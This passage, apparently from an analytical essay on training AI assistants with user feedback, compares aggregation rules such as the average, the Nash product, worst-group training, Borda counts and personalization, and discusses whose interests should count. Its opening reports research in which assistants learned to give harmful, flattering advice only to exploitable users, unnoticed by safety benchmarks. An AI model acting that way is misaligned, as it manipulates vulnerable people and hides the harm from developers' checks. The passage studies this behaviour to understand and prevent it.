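Williams and colleagues also tested their trained assistants on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Often the scores hardly changed, even when every user in training was exploitable. The therapy assistant trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently from the original model.

Such benchmarks use general prompts, which rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Even a benchmark made from a random sample of real conversations could miss it. If 2% of the sample came from exploitable users and the assistant gave all of them a harmful answer, its average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 100, would fall by at most 2 points. A developer would need to examine the results for those users separately, which requires knowing which cues to look for.

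This is also why the problem could look like successful personalization. An assistant that explains a legal term to a novice but not to a lawyer has learned to treat people differently because it gets better ratings that way. The therapy assistant learned to do the same, and its ratings improved too. The developer can't tell from the ratings alone which difference in treatment is helpful.

In *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, Uğuz (2026) compares this kind of unequal harm with indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. The essay is about companion apps that profit from long conversations with vulnerable people, such as children or the recently bereaved. Counting every thumbs-up equally also looks neutral, but it is unclear whether courts would apply discrimination law to it.

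### How far the simulation applies to real assistants

The most obvious objection is that all the ratings were simulated. Williams and colleagues call their own setup for advice on risky acts unrealistic. Their main reply is that only a small minority of real users would have to give similar ratings. Later evidence from real people supports that reply. Cheng's participants preferred replies that took their side, and some of Claude's users gave a thumbs-up to conversations that had apparently led them to believe falsehoods.

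Real feedback also seems to have had unwanted effects in Meta's experiment with hearts and in the GPT-4o update. But in both cases the reported problem was a general change in behaviour, and neither company has reported that the assistant learned to pick out particular users.

A second difficulty is that the researchers planted the cues by giving every exploitable user a background written to suggest the same kind of weakness. This made the pattern easier to learn than it would be among real people. The result held when the backgrounds no longer described these users as gullible, so the assistant wasn't relying on that one label, but the two groups still differed consistently. Nobody has published a test of whether cues in ordinary conversations are clear enough for training to find them.

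The models were small as well. The team got similar increases in harmful behaviour with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. A stronger model could be better at noticing who will reward flattery, but it could also be better at recognizing that its advice is dangerous. The GPT-4o incident suggests that size alone doesn't prevent sycophancy, but it doesn't show whether large models would learn to target particular users.

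The most serious objection is that developers combine user ratings with other rewards. A majority of satisfied users can't protect an exploitable minority, but a reward for safety can, because it applies to the answers that the minority gets. Suppose hearts get a tenth of the combined weight of the other rewards, as in the milder version of Meta's experiment. If the scores are on the same scale, training will favour the harmful answer only when

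0.1 × (its advantage in hearts) > its disadvantage on the other rewards

So the other rewards would outweigh the hearts if they scored the harmful answer lower by just over a tenth of its advantage in hearts. That should easily happen with an answer that encourages someone to take drugs, but it might not with one that wrongly assures a user that her sister is a narcissist. If the other rewards neither favor nor penalize the harmful answer, as was true on average of Anthropic's reward model with disempowering replies, even a small weight on user ratings can decide the outcome.

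Williams and colleagues tried several safeguards, including extra safety training and removing harmful conversations from the training data, but these helped only partly. Their assistants also lacked the full mix of rewards that a large company uses, so the experiment shows that selective harm can arise from ratings, but not how often it does in commercial assistants.

### A product for teenagers

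Developers can also use what they know about users to protect them. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, extra safeguards that it turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. The company promised to alert parents to dangerous conversations and to make ChatGPT imitate a friend less. Its guidelines also forbid encouraging emotional dependence.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT in the weeks before the launch and repeated the tests afterwards, using more than 4,000 prompts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the nonprofit published on October 7, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer users to help in more than a quarter of the mental health conversations that called for it. Some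 protections worked, including its refusal to take part in explicit sexual roleplay, but others got worse.

Part of the problem was that the safeguards missed signs that a user was vulnerable. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, but this triggered no alerts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The system that controlled the safeguards also never switched accounts registered to adults to the teen version, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

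The assessment also found that ChatGPT's teen version encouraged teenagers to keep talking. According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, it had mostly stopped asking follow-up questions to prolong conversations. But it still used other cues to keep teenagers talking, which Common Sense Media called "pervasive even in crisis situations".

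OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work. The test accounts did not belong to real teenagers, and if alerts depend partly on an account's history, new test accounts may trigger fewer alerts than real ones. Relying on history wouldn't help a teenager who mentions suicide on the first day, though. The Institute receives some of its funding from the AI industry, including makers of products it reviews, and says it keeps full editorial control.

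The assessment doesn't show why ChatGPT behaved this way. Training on engagement would be expected to produce invitations to keep talking, but example conversations or written instructions could also produce them. OpenAI could separate these causes by comparing how versions of the model trained with and without user signals respond to the same crisis conversations.

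## Rules for combining the feedback of different users

A developer who trains on feedback from many people needs an *aggregation rule*, a method for combining their judgements into one target. Every training target depends on such a rule, even if nobody chose it. For example, a developer who adds up all the thumbs-up ratings gives someone who rates sixty answers as much weight as sixty people who rate one each.

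### Three rules and one example

Suppose an assistant can answer legal questions in three styles. Style A is brief and technical, style B explains the main terms, and style C explains everything in plain words. The table lists invented scores for how much each style benefits three separate groups of users, from 0 (useless) to 10 (ideal). For now, everyone must get the same style.

| Style | Experts | Novices | Non-native speakers |
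|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Experts supply 70% of the feedback, novices 20% and non-native speakers 10%. The *weighted average* multiplies each group's benefit by its share and adds the results:

average = 0.7 × experts + 0.2 × novices + 0.1 × non-native speakers

The *weighted Nash product*, named after the mathematician John Nash, uses the shares as powers and multiplies instead:

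Nash product = experts^0.7 × novices^0.2 × non-native speakers^0.1

This makes proportional changes matter. Moving from A to B reduces the experts' benefit by a fifth but more than doubles the benefit to each of the other groups.

A *worst-group* rule considers only the lowest benefit in each row, so the shares make no difference.

| Style | Average | Nash product | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
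| A | 7.8 | 6.7 | 2 |
| B | 7.5 | 7.4 | 5 |
| C | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6 |

The average picks A, the Nash product picks B and the worst-group rule picks C.

But suppose the assistant's users are actually 20% experts, 50% novices and 30% non-native speakers. The average is then 4.1 for A, 6.6 for B and 7.6 for C. C also has the highest Nash product, so all three rules now select C. In this example, weighting the groups by their actual shares of users changes the option with the highest average from A to C, the same change that switching to the worst-group rule would make. A developer who debates which rule is fairest but keeps the raw feedback shares may be neglecting the larger problem.

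### Whether one person's 8 is another person's 8

These calculations assume that benefits are comparable between people. If an expert's 10 were worth only as much as a novice's 5, all the experts' scores should be halved. With the original shares, the average would then pick B over A, by 4.7 to 4.3, and the worst-group rule would also pick B. The Nash product would still pick B, because halving one group's scores shrinks the product by the same factor for every style. But it needs a meaningful zero, because adding a point to all of one group's scores can change the winner.

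The rules also assume that the scores measure benefit. If a grieving user gives top marks to advice that will hurt him, every rule here counts him as well served.

### What comparisons leave out

Developers often have only choices between pairs of answers, without scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when those choices depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. Hidden context usually includes the identity of the person judging.

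They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model then ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a score from an old voting method:

Borda count of an answer = the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

In the example, experts rank the styles A, B, C, and everyone else ranks them C, B, A. With the raw feedback shares, A beats each of the others 70% of the time, so its Borda count is 70%. B beats A 30% of the time and C 70% of the time, which gives it 50%, and C gets 30%. Ordinary preference learning therefore picks A. With the corrected shares, C gets 80%, B still gets 50%, and A gets 20%. B can't win outright with any shares, even though it is the best compromise under the Nash product.

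Comparisons show which answer people prefer but not how much they prefer it. If A were worth 8.5 to experts instead of 10, the answer with the highest average value would change from A to B. The experts would still choose A every time, so the Borda count would stay the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and prefer to read about things other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

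Preference learning ranks answers by their average benefit in some cases, such as when people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from this kind of data, however many comparisons it has. They add that giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always an improvement, because it can give the most extreme users too much influence.

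The Borda count also depends on which answers the developer compares. Suppose the developer adds two slightly worse copies of B, which everyone ranks just below B. B now beats both copies 100% of the time, C 70% of the time and A 30% of the time, so its count is 75%. A still gets 70%, so B wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

### Pooled thumbs ratings

A thumbs-up is a judgement of a single answer, so the Borda result doesn't apply to it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people instead gave honest scores on a common scale, a model trained to predict those scores by least squares would recover their average. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a much cruder score, because it shows only whether the answer was good enough for that person.

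Suppose everyone rates every answer and presses thumbs-up when its benefit to them reaches their own threshold. A result based on the raw feedback shares then depends on how demanding people are.

| Benefit needed for a thumbs-up | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| 7 | 70% | 90% | 30% |
| 9 | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Easily satisfied users favour C, stricter ones favour B, and very demanding ones favour A. Thumbs ratings can therefore protect a minority better than comparisons do, because an answer acceptable to everyone can beat one the majority loves. But this protection disappears if the majority becomes harder to please.

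If a user's chance of giving a thumbs-up rose in exact proportion to how much the answer benefited them, the share of thumbs-up ratings would reveal the average benefit. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) cite a similar result for elections in which each person votes for one candidate. Real ratings are unlikely to follow this pattern, especially when people's opinion of an answer affects whether they rate it.

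### How users could game each rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can gain from misreporting their preferences under a Borda count. Suppose experts supply 60% of the feedback. If everyone is honest, style A wins with a count of 60%. But if the other groups pretend to prefer B to C, B beats C every time and beats A 40% of the time. B's count rises to 70%, so B wins and these groups avoid A, the style they like least.

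The other rules have similar weaknesses. Under the worst-group rule, experts who claim that C is worth only 4 to them get B instead, which raises their true benefit from 6 to 8. With the corrected shares, experts could get the same result under the average or the Nash product by claiming that C is worth nothing to them. Under the Nash product, any group can veto an option this way, because a single zero makes the product zero.

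The last column of the table shows how many points experts, who are the majority of raters, lose compared with their favourite style. It uses the raw feedback shares and honest ratings.

| Rule | Data it needs | How a group can game it | Cost to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Comparable scores and group shares | Exaggerate, or rate more often | 0 |
| Nash product | Scores with a true zero and group shares | Claim almost no benefit from a disliked style | 2 |
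| Worst group | Comparable scores and each rater's group | Understate its own benefit | 4 |
| Borda count | Choices between pairs | Rank a strong rival too low | 0 |
| Share of thumbs-up | Ratings of single answers | Press thumbs-down on everything but its favourite | 0 to 4 |

A developer needs to know which groups its users belong to if it wants to correct each group's share of the feedback, but not if it only wants the raw average of the scores it received. Users would have to coordinate to change the result for a large assistant, so an organized campaign is a more realistic threat than ordinary people rating tactically.

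### When training breaks basic rules of voting

The Borda count at least satisfies *Pareto optimality*, which requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer ranks higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a broad class of similar losses, can violate this requirement. The proof covers models that score each answer with a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. These models can fail even when each person's preferences also follow such a sum and every pair of answers gets the same number of comparisons.

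Such training can also violate *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the reward model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, if one exists.

Neither result contradicts the Borda theorem, which assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score. A weighted sum of features is more restricted, because changing the weight on one feature changes the scores of all answers that have it.

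Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, illustrate the problem with an example that has one voter and three answers, one clearly the best and the other two almost identical. Widening the gap between the best answer and the others reduces the training loss a lot, but putting the two similar answers in the right order hardly reduces it. If the weights can't grow without limit, training uses them for the large gap and can rank the two similar answers in the wrong order. When several people vote, their disagreements can limit the weights in this way, because a large gap adds a large penalty for every voter who holds the opposite view.

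More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy constructed failures for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width above one, with limits on their weights. Their proofs don't show how common such failures are.

Choosing the comparisons carefully may help. Hollender and Kraiczy restored Pareto optimality for weighted-sum rewards in an idealized setting where the comparisons evenly cover all the ways answers can differ and the differences are equally large. Majority consistency could still fail in that setting. They also cite work by Procaccia and others on a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss that prevents near-copies from distorting the result.

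Ge and colleagues designed a voting rule that satisfies both conditions, but it replaces the usual training loss with a different procedure. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that can learn from incomplete preferences and violates the two conditions less often than a Bradley-Terry model with weighted-sum rewards.

For an assistant with millions of users, these guarantees are less important than they sound. Thousands of people will rarely all agree about an answer, which is partly why Hollender and Kraiczy apply their results to a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of people. Majority consistency also doesn't protect minorities. With the raw feedback shares, it requires the ranking A, B, C, which gives novices and non-native speakers the style that is worst for them.

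### How far tuning can fall short of the best average

A developer who cares only about the average can still do badly. Gölz and colleagues measure this with *distortion*:

distortion = best average benefit achievable / average benefit after training

Distortion describes the worst case over all possible populations, so a distortion of 2 means that training could achieve as little as half the possible benefit. Benefits range from 0 to 1, and each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with β times the difference in benefit in place of the difference in scores. A higher β means users choose the better answer more reliably. When β is 5, a user picks an ideal answer over a useless one 99.3% of the time.

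If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited users. For β = 5, this is about 2.5. The following invented population shows why. For 20% of users, one answer has a benefit of 1 and all others have none. For the remaining 80%, that answer is useless and each of the others has a benefit of 0.1. The special answer's average benefit is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the others. But it wins almost exactly 50% of its comparisons, because the minority nearly always choose it and the majority only mildly prefer something else. The other answers also tie with one another, so nothing in the data reveals that one answer is 2.5 times as good on average.

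Nash learning from human feedback, which is unrelated to the Nash product, achieves the best possible guarantee. It chooses a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote. In the example with three styles, it would choose style A for everyone, because 70% of the feedback favours A over either alternative.

Ordinary preference tuning has a weaker guarantee. Without a limit on how far the assistant may move from its starting point, its worst-case distortion for β = 5 is more than 2.5 and at most about 6.4. Developers normally set such a limit, and distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The reward model may be accurate about common comparisons but wrong about a rare pair of answers, and the limit can force the assistant to choose between those two answers.

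Gölz and colleagues prove bounds for the worst case, not for a typical assistant. The bounds also concern the average over all users, so a method with low distortion can still serve a small group very badly.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, examined how much a group can lose when everyone shares one reward model. They compare the score the group could get from an assistant tailored to it with the score it gets from the shared one, and prove that

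gap ≥ k × distinctiveness × (1 − the group's share of the feedback)

The group's distinctiveness is how much further its preferences are from some reference group's than the next-furthest group's are. The constant k depends on the features and the training penalty. If the group's share falls from 50% to 10%, this minimum gap rises from 0.5 to 0.9 times k × distinctiveness. The result assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the reward model has no information about who is asking, so it doesn't rule out serving everyone well by adapting to each user.

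The team then tested this with two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of groups in training | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage had occurred by the time one group was twice as large as the other. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the model's accuracy was 5 percentage points higher for the majority than with equal groups, and 28 points lower for the minority, whose choices it predicted correctly less than half the time.

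Their remedy doesn't require group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned users, and repeats the last two steps. After four rounds, it had sorted all the simulated users correctly. *Max-min training* then checks which group gets the lowest reward and updates the assistant to raise that group's reward.

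GPT-4 judged the resulting assistants against the original model on 50 prompts, using three pairs of opposed preferences. Max-min training gave minorities win rates of 56% to 60%, compared with 45% to 46% after ordinary training on the 10-to-1 mixture, and the minority gained at least 10 points in all three tests. The majorities' win rates were 55% to 58%, compared with 54% to 56%, but differences of a few points mean little with so few prompts. The results showed no harm to the majority, perhaps because some answers could please both groups. In a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, the majority wanted cheerful film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and the assistant learned to write reviews that were both.

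Max-min training can give a large group of users no weight. *MPO* (2025) relates it to ordinary averaging, with weights set during training to make the average as low as possible. In the example, if the assistant could use C 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, experts and non-native speakers would each get 6.8 on average, the best any mixture can do for the worst-off group. A weighted average leads to the same compromise if experts get 60% of the weight and non-native speakers get 40%. Novices get none, although they are half of the users in the corrected population, because they are never the worst off.

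*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-group idea to direct preference optimization, which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. The developer labels each comparison with the rater's group and includes the label in the prompt. Training then gives more weight to groups whose choices the assistant has predicted badly so far.

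They tested it on a small model from Google using opinion polls from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It narrowed the gap between countries and improved results for the worst-served one. Judging by the order in which the paper lists the countries, the two groups that started out worst appear to be Egypt and Japan. If so, giving small groups more weight would not have addressed the problem, because Japan had more data than any other country, with 712 examples compared with 309 for China. In simulations, correcting for group size helped when size was the only difference between groups, but had no effect when equally large groups differed in how hard their preferences were to learn.

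Ramesh and colleagues warn that protecting the worst group can lower average performance, and suggest a setting that balances the two. They found little advantage in protecting the worst group when groups were balanced and equally easy to learn. A high loss also doesn't necessarily mean bad service. If members of a group disagree, no assistant can predict all their choices, so the method may keep giving the group extra weight without improving its answers.

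A developer with no information about groups can still find out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Some raters in the dataset had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the models weren't given that information. The estimates were less certain when the team mixed the two kinds of data, which revealed the disagreement. Ranking answers by the low end of the range instead of a single score reduced the rate at which the reward model preferred a harmful answer from 25% to 13%. The same approach could flag answers that some users like and others hate, but it couldn't identify those users.

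### Giving different users different answers

Much of the conflict in the example arises because everyone gets the same style. If the assistant could give A to experts and C to everyone else, each group would get its favourite. With the corrected shares, the average benefit would be 8.4, compared with 7.6 if everyone got C.

Mistakes reduce that advantage quickly. An expert who gets C loses 4 points, a novice who gets A loses 5, and a non-native speaker who gets A loses 6. If the assistant misclassifies every group at the same rate e, then

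average benefit = 8.4 − 5.1 × e

so adapting is better than giving everyone C only if e is below about 16%. Kimi K2.6 guessed people's English proficiency correctly just 70% of the time and their education no better than chance. An assistant with so little information would do better to use C unless it has clear evidence that the user is an expert, or to ask.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows what a developer can achieve when it does know each user's groups. The method learns a mixture of answers for each group and blends these mixtures for users who belong to several groups, such as an expert who is also a non-native speaker. With enough data, each group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. The guarantee is much stronger if members of a group share a favourite answer. The error depends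 on how many people from the group take part, so a group that makes up 1% of users needs about a hundred times as many comparisons overall as one that includes everybody.

The researchers tested the adaptive method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate one comparison per person. Distortion for the worst-served of six overlapping groups averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 when Nash learning chose one mixture for everyone. A distortion of 1.28 means that the group's best fixed mixture would have given it 28% more benefit than the shared mixture did. Even an untrained mixture that picked each coffee with equal probability did better than Nash learning, averaging 1.12 for its own worst-served group. All six groups did better with the adaptive method, so it did not make the majority worse off.

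Results were similar for answers to "Why is the sky blue?", but those ratings came from an AI model playing different personas. Brodkey and colleagues also chose some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average, which makes adapting look more useful than it would be for randomly chosen groups.

Group labels can also turn adaptation into stereotyping, and a better average for a group doesn't help the members who are unlike the rest of it. An assistant that links halting English with ignorance would give style C to an expert engineer who writes that way, and she might never learn that style A exists. Models already write simpler explanations for students described as poor, and they exaggerate differences in style when a prompt names the writer's social class.

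### Learning one person's preferences

Personal reward models avoid group labels by learning from each user's own choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that turns several choices by the same person into a short list of numbers summarizing their preferences. The reward model uses this list as an extra input, so it can give the same answer different scores for different people. A new user needs to make only a few choices, and the developer needs no information about their background.

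Poddar and colleagues tested this with two simulated users, one who always chose the more helpful answer and one who always chose the more honest one. With a Llama 2 model, the personal reward model predicted 76% of choices correctly and the ordinary one 47%. With four types of user and a smaller model, the figures were 61% and 53%. These gains are larger than everyday use would produce, because the team removed the comparisons on which all the simulated users agreed. An ordinary reward model can hardly beat chance when two users always disagree and it has no information about which one is choosing. The language tests also measured only predictions, not whether an assistant trained on them gave better answers.

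Later methods infer a user's needs by reasoning in words about their past choices, or place the user on predefined scales. *EpiPersona* (2026), which reviews these approaches, notes that there is little preference data for each individual. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers that are equally good in general but differ in how well they meet one user's needs, and even the best current models struggle to recognize which answer suits that user better.

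Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that Poddar's method sometimes stops using its summary of the user and uses one reward model for everyone. This can happen when choices are few or noisy and the rest of the network is powerful enough to predict most of them without the summary. To detect the failure, they reversed all of a user's choices and checked whether the summary changed. In a failed model it stayed almost the same, even though the reversed choices implied opposite tastes. They reduced the problem by training the network to give users with opposite tastes mirror-image summaries.

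The users discussed in the first argument are the least likely to provide enough feedback for personalization. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) reports that about 50 examples from a user were enough to adapt a reward model that could then steer an assistant. In the invented example of an assistant with daily and occasional users, a daily user gives three ratings a month and would reach 50 in about a year and a half. An occasional user, who gives one every twenty months, would need 83 years. Personalization that relies on voluntary ratings would therefore mainly benefit the frequent users who already dominate the pooled data.

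Asking people directly would help. Poddar's method can choose the questions that reveal most about a user, which halved the number of questions needed in simulated robot tasks. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Mahbub et al., 2026) addresses how to divide a limited budget for human feedback between different types of user, according to priorities that the developer states openly. A developer could spend this budget on asking people who rarely rate anything, instead of giving huge weights to the few ratings they do submit.

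Personal reward models are harder to game in ways that harm other users, since a user who gives false feedback mostly affects their own answers. Their main drawback for the majority is the computing power they need, though training a separate assistant for each user would be expensive. But they worsen the problem raised by the second argument. In the simulated therapy experiment, the assistant had to find cues that revealed which users would reward harmful encouragement. A personal reward model would supply that information directly, and the better it predicted a user's ratings, the more precisely it could identify what kind of flattery works on them.

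## Whose interests should count for more

The average, the Nash product and the worst-group rule can each pick a different answer from the same scores. Which rule a developer ought to use is a moral question about whose interests matter and how much, and mathematics can't settle it. Philosophers and economists have proposed answers to similar questions about votes, incomes and medicine, and four of these proposals also apply to user feedback. Each combines a factual claim with a claim about fairness.

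| Answer | Claim about the facts | Claim about fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Every interaction counts equally | People use an assistant more when it is worth more to them | A benefit matters equally whoever gets it |
| Every person counts equally | Everyone has a stake in how the assistant behaves, however often they use it | Nobody's interests matter more than anyone else's |
| Worse-off people count for more | Some people are much worse off than others, and better answers would help them | A benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has less |
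| Better judges count for more | Some people can tell a good answer from a bad one more reliably | People who judge better should have more say |

### Counting messages or counting people

Someone who sends 300 messages a month is affected by changes in the assistant more often than someone who sends 20, so it seems reasonable for them to have more influence. But use is a poor measure of value. A person may send five messages because the first four answers were useless, or chat for hours because they are lonely. One question about an eviction notice can matter more than a year of requests to polish emails. And people who can't use the product, perhaps because it handles their language badly, send no messages and so get no weight.

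Someone who defends counting interactions could reply that a developer should weight each interaction by what is at stake. The defender would then keep the claim about fairness but give up the factual claim, because the developer would no longer be inferring value from use.

The alternative of counting people equally can mean two things. The invented assistant from earlier has 20 daily users, who each send 300 messages a month, and 80 occasional users, who each send 20. Suppose a change makes every answer to a daily user 1 point better and every answer to an occasional user 2 points worse, and that a point is worth the same to everyone. Across a month's messages, the gain is 6,000 points and the loss is 3,200, so a developer who counts interactions makes the change. A developer who first averages the effect on each person's answers finds a gain of 1 point for 20 people and a loss of 2 points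 for 80, and rejects the change.

But over the month, each daily user gains 300 points and each occasional user loses 40. If the developer adds these up, counting everyone's points the same, the result is again 6,000 points gained against 3,200 lost. Utilitarians, who want to maximize total wellbeing, treat people equally in this sense, and here they would agree with the developer who counts messages. Someone who rejects the change has to think that each person has a claim to good answers that doesn't grow with use, much as a citizen has one vote however many hours they spend on politics.

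Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace the usual case for equal weights to the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose everyone, including the AI system, chooses consistently between gambles, people agree about the odds, and the system prefers one outcome to another whenever all the people do. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the system must then maximize a weighted sum of people's *utilities*, numbers that represent how strongly each person prefers each outcome.

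The proof doesn't determine the weights. To set them, Harsanyi imagined someone choosing for a whole society without knowing which member they would be. If they thought every position equally likely and cared only about their expected utility, they would weight everyone equally. In the invented example, they would have a 20% chance of gaining 300 points and an 80% chance of losing 40, for an expected gain of 28. So they would make the change, even though it hurts four people out of five. The thought experiment can also cover people who don't use the assistant yet, if the developer includes them among the possible positions.

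Many people will find it unfair that large gains for a few regular users can outweigh losses for everyone else. A utilitarian can answer that these losses are small, and that a serious one, such as missing a court deadline, would count heavily in the sum. That answer works better in theory than in practice, because a thumbs-down doesn't show how much someone lost. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone can compare benefits across people without making further moral assumptions, although they accept that some comparisons are easy. For example, one person's severe illness clearly matters more than another's inconvenience of wearing a mask.

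### Priority for the worse off

The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment and reached a different conclusion. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that people who didn't know their place in society would refuse to risk a bad life for the chance of a better one. They would accept inequalities in income and power only if these worked to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls called this the *difference principle*.

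Derek Parfit later described a milder position, the *priority view*. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, but a large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh a smaller one to someone worse off.

Harsanyi attacked Rawls's principle in 1975 with a medical example. Two people have pneumonia, but there is only one dose of antibiotic. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other is also dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. If the worst-off person always comes first, the dying patient should get the drug, which Harsanyi thought plainly wrong. A developer would make a similar mistake by improving an assistant's answers slightly for one small group while making them much worse for everyone else.

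Rawls answered that he meant the principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for small decisions such as how a doctor treats patients. This protects the principle but makes it less useful to a developer, since tuning a chatbot looks more like a small decision. That may change if people come to need an assistant to claim benefits or get medical advice, because its importance will then be closer to that of a public institution. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) expected AI to become a foundational technology comparable to basic internet infrastructure.

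Parfit's view avoids the problem in Harsanyi's example more simply. Even if a benefit to the dying patient counts ten times as much, a few more months for that patient can still count for less than the other patient's remaining decades. But the priority view doesn't specify the multiplier, so two developers could both accept it and still weight users very differently.

Deciding who is worse off is a harder problem for developers. Rawls measured advantage by things like rights, opportunities, income and wealth, not by satisfaction. By that measure, the surgeon who asks how to prune a pear tree has no claim to priority, however bad her answer is, while the database engineer in Dhaka may have one even if her answers are adequate. The recently widowed finance professor has had an advantaged life but is suffering now, and philosophers who favour giving priority to the worse off disagree about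 whether her present suffering should count.

Training for the worst-served group instead prioritizes users by the quality of the answers they get, so it could put the surgeon first. Hashimoto and colleagues compared the aim of their robust objective to Rawls's theory, but a group that gets bad answers isn't necessarily disadvantaged in Rawls's sense. His theory therefore doesn't directly support favouring novices as such. It gives more support for favouring marginalized users, provided that better answers would improve their lives and not just their ratings.

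A developer can also apply the priority view when choosing who judges. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest selecting annotators from the people most exposed to a particular harm, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. For instance, if most annotators don't notice antisemitic tropes, weighting all annotators equally will produce an assistant that repeats them. They add that the people most affected by a harm often know the most about it, so even someone who rejects the priority view has a reason to listen to them.

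### More weight for better judges

In 1861, John Stuart Mill proposed giving nearly every adult a vote and educated people extra votes. He thought only better judgement, not wealth, could justify the extra votes, and he wanted to limit them so that the educated couldn't outvote everyone else. AI developers do something similar when they pay specialists to judge answers. Giving skilled people's input more weight can also help beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a customer support tool whose developer gave extra weight to the best agents' conversations, and the weakest agents gained most.

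But knowing the facts doesn't give anyone authority over what another person wants. A pharmacist knows whether a dose is safe but not whether a particular patient would rather be in pain or drowsy. The philosopher David Estlund similarly argues that in politics an expert may be right, but that doesn't make them the boss. Extra votes for the educated would also tend to go to people who already have other advantages, and would give their blind spots more influence.

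The best reply is to give experts weight on some questions and not on others. A pharmacist can decide what dose is safe, and the patient can decide whether the relief is worth the drowsiness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators are usually judging whether an answer is good of its kind, for instance whether it is true or follows the instructions, rather than reporting their own preferences. Some people judge this better than others.

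Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that can write copyrighted short stories. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy having such a model, most might say yes. Counting their answers equally would be a fair way to estimate enjoyment but a bad way to decide whether the model should write the stories, because copyright holders also have a claim. They suggest that copyright holders might even deserve a veto.

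A user who gives an answer a thumbs-up is judging its facts, length and tone all at once, so the developer can't tell which of them led to the rating.

### Ratings or interests

Besides deciding how much weight each person gets, a developer has to decide whether to weigh people's ratings or their interests. Suppose someone asks how to get mould off bathroom tiles. One answer explains in two sentences how to use diluted bleach. Another adds that mixing bleach with an acidic descaler releases toxic chlorine gas. A novice who doesn't know this prefers the short answer because she wants to get on with the job, and experienced cleaners prefer it because they already know the danger. No weighting of these ratings would favour the answer with the warning, because everyone prefers the short one.

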